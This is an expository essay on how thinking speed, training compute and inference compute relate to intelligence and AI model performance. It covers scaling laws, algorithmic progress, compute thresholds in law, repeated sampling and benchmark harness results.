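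Hutter then imagines a virtual world of emulated people. If extra computing power speeds up the people and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change in their own world. If they can see the real world, it appears to slow down, and the people in it seem slower but no less clever. If the extra power is used to add inhabitants instead, each one thinks at the same speed as before. Their society may invent more each year, but Hutter finds no clear link between the size of a group and the intelligence of its decisions.

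Observers in the real world would see the virtual society speed up until they couldn't follow it. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might be unable to tell the society's activity from random noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. So a speed explosion could happen without the inhabitants or the observers ever noticing an intelligence explosion.

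If the thinker speeds up but its surroundings don't, it has more time to think between events, which should improve its decisions. However, it gets less new information per hour of thought. How much the extra time helps depends on how much room there is for improvement. A perfect tic-tac-toe player gains nothing from it. Perfect play also exists in chess, but working it out would take far too much computation, so extra thinking keeps improving the moves.

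Hutter accepts that the boundary between speed and intelligence isn't sharp. Many programs give better answers the longer they run, as AI models often do when they use more computation per answer. A faster computer running such a program gives a better answer by a deadline, but if there is no deadline, a slower computer can reach the same answer later. The universal intelligence measure has no deadlines, so speed doesn't raise the score.

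### Speed at a price

The economist Robin Hanson keeps speed and ability separate in *The Age of Em* (2016), his forecast of an economy run by emulated people, or "ems". An em's ability depends on who was scanned. Employers mostly use copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people, and they decide separately how fast to run each copy.

Running an em faster gets its work done sooner but does not make it cleverer. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range of speeds. For the price of one em at 1,000 times human speed, which he expects to be about typical, an employer could run a thousand ems at human speed. The thousand would be better for answering customers' calls, while the single fast em would be better for writing a program in which each part depends on the last, or for beating a competitor to an invention. Retired ems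 would run slowly because it is cheaper.

Hanson also expects ems to become less mentally flexible as they gain experience, as people do, and eventually to retire. Faster ems would therefore retire sooner, and one running at 1,000 times human speed would finish a 50-year career in 18 days.

Whether the price of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed depends on hardware that doesn't exist yet. Hanson allows that above some speed the price may rise faster than that. Present simulations suggest that communication between chips will strongly affect what that speed is.

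### Quick reactions and extra time

Nobody can yet run a human brain at a different speed. The closest evidence comes from people who think at different speeds and from people given different amounts of time for the same task.

In 2001, Ian Deary and colleagues reported on 900 Scottish adults in their fifties who had taken a reaction test and an intelligence test. People who were quicker to press the right one of four buttons tended to score higher on the intelligence test, with a correlation of 0.49. When there was only one button to press, the correlation was 0.31. Reaction speed in the four-button test therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in intelligence scores. But speed may not be the cause, because good health or steady attention could improve both results.

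An American trial called ACTIVE tested this more directly by training one group of older adults to process visual information quickly. They got faster at it, but their memory and reasoning improved no more than those of people who had no training. The training may have been too narrow to speed up thinking in general, so the trial is only modest evidence that speed adds little by itself.

Chess shows more clearly how much thinking time adds to ability. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon (1996) studied exhibitions in which Kasparov played four to eight strong opponents at once, which left him much less time for each move. His results corresponded to a rating of about 2,650, only about 100 points below his tournament rating. If he had between a quarter and an eighth of his usual time, each halving lowered his performance by 33 to 50 points, compared with about 73 points for each halving of a computer's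 power.

If a club player rated 1,500 gained points at Kasparov's rate, a million times more thinking time, or about 20 doublings, would raise the rating to between 2,160 and 2,500. The player would reach grandmaster strength at best and would still lose most games to Kasparov. This is a long extrapolation from an eightfold difference in thinking time, and the real gain would probably be smaller, because players eventually run out of moves they think are worth examining. More time improves almost everyone's moves but changes the ranking of players little. Bruce Burns (2004) found that results in very fast chess, with less than 5% of the normal time, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings.

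### Ten bits per second

Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured how fast people process information, using bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among eight such options takes three bits. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes a 1952 experiment by William Hick in which reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of options, so the time per bit stayed roughly constant.

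Zheng and Meister collected estimates of this kind for many activities. A very fast typist produces two words per second, with about five characters in each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. The rate falls sharply when the typist copies random letters. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. It has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or about 12 per second. The record for memorizing the order of a shuffled pack of cards corresponds to 18 bits per second, and top players of the strategy game StarCraft manage about 10.

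By contrast, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues that the fingers are not the bottleneck, because people take in information for a task at about the same rate as they act on it. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, for example, spend about as long studying the cube beforehand as turning it.

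The figure of about 10 bits per second is a loose summary. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. The rate also depends on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second based on sounds and about 13 based on words. These differences are small compared with the hundred-million-fold gap between the information rates of the senses and behavior, but they would matter if the rate were used to compare two people.

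Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He found the argument nearly airtight for conscious tasks. Jiang similarly points out that the estimate for solving a Rubik's cube counts the decision to turn a face but not the work of gripping the cube and coordinating the fingers. Jiang also considers it an open question whether people have a faster inner stream of plans that never shows in their behavior. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador is more confident that there is a limit, telling Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, which neural engineering may be unable to remove.

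Even a precise rate wouldn't measure ability. A typist copying out a mathematical proof at 120 words per minute produces 10 bits per second. A mathematician who writes 500 words of original proof in an eight-hour day produces about 0.09 bits per second, less than a hundredth of the typist's rate. The rate measures only how much text each person writes, so it doesn't reflect how hard the proof was to find.

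Zheng and Meister point out that people follow only one line of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one by one. A person running 1,000 times faster could examine 1,000 lines in the time an ordinary person takes for one. That would be a huge advantage in searching through known possibilities, but it wouldn't help if the right move never occurred to the player.

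### Where speed replaces quality

Faster thinking can substitute for better thinking when a person could finish the task given enough time, keep the intermediate results in memory or on paper, recognize a good answer, and work without waiting for anything else. Examples include checking a long proof, finding a fault in a large program, searching an archive, and planning a complicated timetable that only has to be adequate. Finding the best possible timetable may require comparing so many combinations that even a millionfold speed-up would let the planner handle only a few more classes.

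Faster thinking is of limited help in learning physical skills. Jiang describes learning to ride a bicycle as a cycle of making an error, feeling it and correcting it, and that cycle can't run faster than the body and the bicycle allow. Someone thinking a million times faster would have a long time to reflect on each fall, but would still need to practice. Faster thinking also can't supply missing facts or predict the result of a fair lottery.

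The benefit of speed is hard to judge for problems that depend on an original idea. Andrew Wiles worked mostly alone for about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem before he announced a proof in 1993, and then needed another year and a colleague's help to repair a mistake. At 10,000 times normal speed, seven years of work would take about six hours, so speed would clearly have helped Wiles. An average mathematics student running at that speed for seven years would have 70,000 years to work on the problem. The student might eventually find a proof, or might spend most of that time repeating the same failed attempts, and nobody has evidence from an effort anywhere near that long.

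## Training computation and the performance of AI models

Developers routinely test how computation affects AI models by training models with different amounts of it and giving them the same exams. Nobody can yet run a similar test on an emulated brain. More training computation reduces the errors a model makes when it predicts text, and models that predict text better usually do better on exams. The prediction errors shrink so regularly that developers can forecast them before a large training run begins. Exam scores are harder to forecast, partly because they depend on a lot besides computation.

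### From computation to prediction error

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens is therefore 6 × N × D operations.

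The same total can pay for a large model that reads little or a small model that reads a lot. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance, then used the answer to build a model called Chinchilla. They summarized their results in a formula for loss, the standard measure of prediction error:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, then averaging the results. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 13.5%. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because a writer's choice of words isn't fully predictable. A ÷ N^α is the extra error from having too few parameters, and B ÷ D^β is the extra error from training on too little text.

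The published values for this formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colors of the dots in a chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program, which stopped too early because it averaged errors that it should have summed.

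| | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The corrected ratio of 20 matches the one Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla, which came from their two other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports fits using three different counts of the models' parameters, all of which gave a ratio of about 20.

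Training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. Ten times as much computation would allow 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as many tokens, which would lower the loss to 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211.

The part of the loss that training can remove therefore falls by a third, but the total falls by less than 3%. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%. Halving the removable part would take about 50 times as much computation. The published values predict a similar gain from the tenfold increase, but a developer who relied on them would have used far too much of the computation on text.

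A curve is called a power law when each tenfold increase in a resource cuts the removable error by the same proportion. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) explains this curve by the way patterns occur in text. A few patterns are very common and many are rare, and models learn the common ones first. Suppose a pattern's frequency falls with its rank to the power 1.5, an example value from the paper. To cut the removable error tenfold, a model must then learn 100 times as many patterns. The rarest of these is 1,000 times less common than the rarest it knew before, so the model needs 1,000 times as much text. That makes the exponent β one third, close to the corrected 0.37, but a different example value would give a different exponent.

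Like any power law, this one may not hold outside its measured range. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, stress that an exponent describes one family of models over the range used to fit it. Different data or training methods can change both the exponent and the loss that remains at the end.

### From prediction error to exam scores

A language model's loss weights patterns by how often they occur, which is a poor guide to their importance. A rare pattern might be trivial, such as the name of a minor river, or important, such as a step that makes a proof work. A rise from 13.9% to 14.6% in the probability a model gives the correct next token doesn't show whether the model has learned to do long multiplication.

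*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims that enthusiasts for larger models often combine. The weak claim is that loss falls as a power law of computation. This is testable, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider it uninteresting unless lower loss brings new abilities. The strong claim is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. They think nobody can refute this claim, because its supporters don't predict which abilities will appear or when.

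The strong claim draws on a well-known observation in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. The paper calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so its appearance can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models.

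Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. In the results that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces, scores that accept only a completely correct answer jump, while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly. Simple arithmetic gives the same effect. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right, its chance of a perfect answer is that chance raised to the tenth power.

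| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect ten-token answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When a long answer counts as correct only if every token is right, a model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per token seems to have learned almost nothing, while one that improves from 80% to 99% seems to have made a breakthrough. Schaeffer's team also deliberately produced jumps in the scores of vision models by choosing a stricter metric.

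A smooth rise in the partial-credit score that Schaeffer's team used for arithmetic doesn't show that a model was gradually learning to add. The penalty depends on how many tokens would have to change to correct the answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724. Changing one digit produces the correct answer, 9,724, so the model gets most of the credit for a sum that is wrong by 7,000.

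All-or-nothing scoring explains some jumps but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses multiple-choice exams to test snapshots of models saved during training. The probability that a model gave to the right option, like its accuracy, began to improve only once its loss had fallen below a certain level. Someone who had tracked the accuracy of single tokens could have predicted the jump in the table, but a threshold that appears in every kind of score gives forecasters much less warning.

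### FLOP as a local currency

In 2023, the computer scientist Boaz Barak defended a more modest role for hardware figures, proposing FLOP as a "local" unit of intelligence rather than a scale that could rank people, elephants and GPT-4. The unit would be valid among models that share a general design and whose developers follow the best practice of the day. He compared it to the dollar, which measures wealth fairly well within one country at one time, but not across centuries.

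Barak knew that small models sometimes beat large ones. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it to follow instructions and hold conversations. On a ranking based on users' preferences, some well-tuned models could compete with models that had at least ten times as many parameters, and so roughly 100 times the training compute. Barak thought these smaller models were more useful rather than more intelligent, because nearly all of a model's intelligence came from pretraining, which took more than 99.9% of the computation at the time. The distinction is reasonable, but anyone could use it to dismiss any counterexample by calling a smaller model that does better "more useful". Testing the theory requires treating exam scores as evidence of intelligence, even when fine-tuning has improved them.

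Models from a single family provide the fairest test. Over eight months in 2024, Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow used them to estimate how exam scores rise with pretraining compute, then applied the trend to OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5, which tmychow says used ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, scored at least as well as the trend predicted. This supports Barak's view, at least for models built in nearly the same way.

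Training compute predicts performance less closely in larger collections of models. In the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues studied, a tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by about 2.2, after adjusting for developer and release period. That would raise a score of 20% to about 36%, or 50% to about 69%. But a 41-fold spread in efficiency remained after those adjustments, which affects scores as much as a 41-fold difference in training compute. Two models with the same training compute, developer and release period could therefore score 35% and 65%. On a test of hard mathematics, the spread in efficiency was 186-fold.

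Despite this spread, compute may limit how well a model can perform, even with the best fine-tuning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models to estimate, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the best 2% of fine-tuned models exceeded. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

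Zhang and colleagues found that a model straight from pretraining often scored lower than another that had used less compute. The upper limit of fine-tuned models' scores rose with compute much more consistently. On four of the six tests, a limit estimated from one period's models also held for the next period's. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding it.

These results fit a weaker version of Barak's claim, in which compute indicates a model's potential. They don't show that the relationship between compute and scores stays stable for long, because the periods in the main comparison were mostly three months. Even if better methods tripled the effectiveness of each FLOP every year, three months of progress would be equivalent to only 1.3 times as much compute, which could be too little to notice. Taking compute into account also reduced the average penalty for wrong forecasts on the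 next period's models by only about a fifth, compared with using a single ceiling that ignored compute.

### The same score for less computation

The relationship between training compute and performance changes a lot over several years, because developers learn to get more from each FLOP. Researchers usually measure this "algorithmic progress" by how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 each year (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3), often rounded to 3. Ho and colleagues estimated higher rates using the capability scale behind Epoch's index.

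*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives much higher estimates. It covers models released from 2023 to 2025 and tracks, for each level of capability, the model that reached it with the least training compute so far. The median rate was a 16-fold reduction in the compute needed per year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, was about 60-fold.

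The data of Mertens and colleagues alone produce most of this range, depending on which question is chosen. The table's annual rates for their data are approximate conversions from changes over roughly two years.

| Source | Question | Annual fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | How much did pretraining methods improve, 2012–2023? | 2.7-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | How much did methods shared across the industry improve? | 3.5-fold |
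| Mertens and colleagues | How little compute did any major developer need for a fixed score? | 7-fold |
| MIRI | How little compute did any developer need for a given capability? | 16- to 60-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | How little compute did any developer need for a fixed score? | 90-fold |

Tracking record-holders gives faster rates of progress than tracking the average, especially if the sample includes small developers. A small developer can train its model on the answers of a much larger one, a technique called distillation, and the small model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed only 3% of its training compute. This saving depended on the original model already existing, so it doesn't mean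 that someone could have trained the first model of that quality with 3% of the compute.

The MIRI figures also include improvements from training after pretraining, which the estimate of 2.7 largely leaves out. Some of these improvements may apply mainly to exams, because later models are more likely to have seen similar questions in training. The result also depends on the chosen level of performance. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that early image-recognition models can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so better methods seem to contribute little. At a hard target, which an early model might never reach at any feasible size, better methods seem to account for nearly all of the improvement.

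*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. One is based on the loss of older models, another on the prices of recent open models, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Because the estimates have such different bases, they could agree by accident. In its newsletter, Epoch AI estimates progress of about 10 times a year for all training combined, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, a width that seems about right for the evidence.

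### Effective compute

Effective compute corrects for these gains, but the correction is circular if researchers infer it from test scores. Suppose a new model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores as well as an old one that took 10²⁵. Researchers infer a tenfold gain and credit the new model with 10²⁵ effective FLOP. If they then plot scores against effective compute, the two models will fall on the same point, whatever the actual relationship between compute and ability.

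One way to avoid this circularity is to measure the gain by experiment and then use it to predict something else. For the first step, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models, changed one feature of the design or training at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half the computation. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

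The small improvements accounted for very little of the total gain between 2012 and 2023, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000-fold. The largest gain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more computation to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the much larger models of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer and the better balance of parameters and text contributed 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

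If this is right, the factor by which a better method reduces the computation needed depends on the scale of training. The transformer might reduce it by a factor of 8 for a student with one computer and by a factor of hundreds for a large company. Some of the apparently steady invention would then be the growing benefit of two old ideas as developers spend more on computation. However, the results are extrapolated a very long way. The transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of the 10²³ to which the results are extended. The newsletter attributes more of the progress to better training data, which these experiments didn't test.

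### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models used to fit the idea that more compute means more ability very well. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each main GPT release used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Pretraining GPT-5 would have required 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

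GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5, although it used less training compute. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, in its "high" setting, scores 2.65. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and scored 0.49 units higher, though some of that gain probably came from two years of better methods. GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5, about as much as frontier models usually gain in a year.

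The main reason is that OpenAI put more effort into training a smaller model after pretraining. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, receives a reward for good answers and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to them. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for being correct, whereas pretraining rewards it for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. A FLOP of reinforcement learning may therefore raise a mathematics score far more than a FLOP of pretraining. The high setting also lets GPT-5 do a lot of computation before it answers, which training compute does not include.

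This comparison contradicts Barak's claim in its original form, because the two models came from the same company in the same year and the one with less training compute was more capable. Barak could reply that his unit applied only while pretraining took nearly all the computation. The claim would then still hold for 2023, but it would be much less useful afterwards, because anyone using the unit would first have to know how a developer divided its compute between the kinds of training.

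Outsiders rarely know how much computation companies use after pretraining, and Epoch AI reports that there is too little public data to estimate a trend. For the leading closed models of 2026, there are no reliable estimates of even total training compute, so nobody outside the companies can check whether these models follow the older relationship between compute and performance. Studies of open models can't replace the missing data, because the companies with the most computing power may use it differently.

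Computation may also have contributed more to GPT-5 than its training compute indicates, because that figure leaves out the experiments developers run to find out which training methods work. The comparison therefore shows that a model can improve without a larger training run, but not that a company with less computing power overall could have produced GPT-5. Epoch AI doesn't treat the decline in training compute as a new trend, since it expects GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5 did.

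### Thresholds in law

Governments have used training compute as a rough sign of capability. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer has additional obligations. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

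In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that none of these rules attaches any obligation to the computation a model uses after training. He also summarizes an objection from the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls compute thresholds shortsighted. She argues that more training compute doesn't always mean more risk, which GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 illustrate if capability is a guide to risk. She also argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes over time. Algorithmic progress supports this, because the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. A model below the threshold can therefore be as capable as some models above it.

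Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter. A developer can calculate a model's training compute at almost no cost before training begins, when there is no model to test. Regulators can then reserve expensive tests of dangerous capabilities for the models that need them. Ansari accepts thresholds as a useful way to identify models that might be highly capable, but not as sufficient regulation by themselves.

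It is reasonable to use training compute as a filter as long as it only adds models to the list for closer examination. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a rule of this kind, which would assess a system's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors where people use it, and its purpose and safety record, and then apply the strictest level of control that any of these calls for. Training compute is one of three indicators of capability, alongside exam scores and tests for dangerous abilities, and Toh and Jain want it to set "a floor, not a ceiling". High training compute would be enough to bring a model under stricter control, and a model that did well on the tests would face the same control even if its training compute was low. This would be expensive, because someone would still have to test the models below the threshold, and there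 are far more of those.

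## Computation spent while answering

A finished model can do very different amounts of computation on the same question. At two operations per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters does about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as much. (The true figure is higher, because the model also looks back over all the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one.)

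### Serial and parallel work

A chain of reasoning is serial because each token depends on the ones before it. A chain ten times as long therefore takes about ten times as long to write, even with more machines. Repeated sampling is parallel because the model makes many separate attempts at the same question, so a hundred machines can make a hundred attempts in about the time one attempt takes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) classifies tree search as a hybrid. A tree-search program extends several partial solutions at once, drops the unpromising ones and extends the rest again. It can work on different branches in parallel, but it must take the steps along each branch in order.

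A job can also be split among several agents, which are copies of a model with tools. They work in parallel until one needs another's result, and this waiting limits the speedup, as Amdahl's formula describes. If the job needs every part, and each of ten agents has an independent 90% chance of finishing its part, the chance of finishing the job is about 35%. By contrast, ten repeated samples of a single task, each with the same 90% chance, would almost certainly include a success.

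### Repeated sampling

If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated attempts help language models solve problems. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. One benchmark was SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real faults in published software, each with tests that the repaired program must pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time limited to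 one attempt fixed 43%.

The gain is large, but much smaller than the formula gives if every fault has the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt. Five attempts would then have fixed 58% of the faults, rather than the actual 29.6%, and 250 would have fixed practically all of them. The model fixes some faults almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts on the easy ones are wasted.

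This also helps explain why coverage often rises by a similar amount for each tenfold increase in attempts, as Brown and colleagues found on several tasks. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems with a one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 chance of being solved per attempt. Each tenfold increase in attempts then adds roughly the same number of solved problems.

More attempts can only produce answers that training has already made reasonably likely. Eight models from the Pythia family solved no competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, probably because their training included too little code. Gemma-2B, another small model, improved from 0.02% to 7.1% on the same problems with repeated attempts.

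### Recognizing the right answer

Coverage is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Software tests can be used for this on SWE-bench, and a proof checker can be used in formal mathematics. Brown and colleagues had no such verifier for the word problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. The researchers tried three ways to choose an answer without knowing the solution: taking the most common answer, using a second model to score the attempts, and combining the two. The largest improvement from any of these methods between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

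Voting fails when a particular wrong answer appears more often than the right one, and more attempts make the wrong result more certain. If the right answer appears in 1% of attempts and the wrong one in 30%, 10,000 attempts produce about 100 votes for the right answer and 3,000 for the wrong one.

An imperfect verifier has a similar problem. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of answering correctly, and the tests pass every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 10 will be right and about 100 will be wrong but pass. An answer that passes has about a 9% chance of being right, and more attempts wouldn't change that. Real tests have faults too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program. In a set of programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions listed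 as correct.

Coverage can also overstate what a model knows, because a lucky guess counts as a success. With 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, where many answers are short enough to guess. The researchers checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers from the much stronger Llama model, on easier school problems, and found over 90% of it sound. This suggests that Llama's correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses, but it is weak evidence about Pythia's.

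### Training against search in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex using AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself with the help of a tree search. The size of the search can be changed after training, so Jones could vary the computation used for playing separately from the computation used for training.

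On a nine-by-nine board, a network trained with ten times as much computation played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, until play was perfect. These figures imply that ten times as much search added roughly 425 points.

Whether to use more computation for training or for search depends on how many games the network will play. Suppose it takes 10¹⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹² to play a game. Ten times as much training would take another 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and save about 9.3 × 10¹¹ per game, so it would reduce total computation only after about 96,000 games. Someone who wanted only a hundred very good games would do better to use the computation for search.

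Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than during training, since a search has to find a good move in only one position while training has to improve play in all of them. Instead, the measured rate of exchange between the two was close to even. Jones also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. Jones says this similarity may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, extra computation in Hex works much like extra attempts.

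The exchange rate of 15 probably doesn't apply to other tasks. Hex has simple rules and a clear winner, and on this board Jones could compare the networks with a program that plays perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but those gains don't establish that training compute can be exchanged for search at the same rate.

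Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a theory in which a language model answers by taking a random walk through a network of learned skills. They derive formulas for the chance of success and the computation used when the model reasons in chains, in trees or by repeated sampling. In their theory, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, and the best method depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model. Experiments had already shown both patterns, so reproducing them is only a modest test of the theory.

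### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, consists of short games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores more for using fewer actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one OpenAI model at six settings of reasoning effort and in two harnesses. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published all the results on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

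| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost (rounded), Standard | Cost (rounded), Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

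The harness mattered more than the effort setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize also found that Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter harness on the combinations of game and setting that it solved in both.

Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both harnesses, probably because thinking more before each move prevented many wasted moves. The effort setting is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a whole game takes. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is close to the kind of efficiency Chollet wanted to measure.

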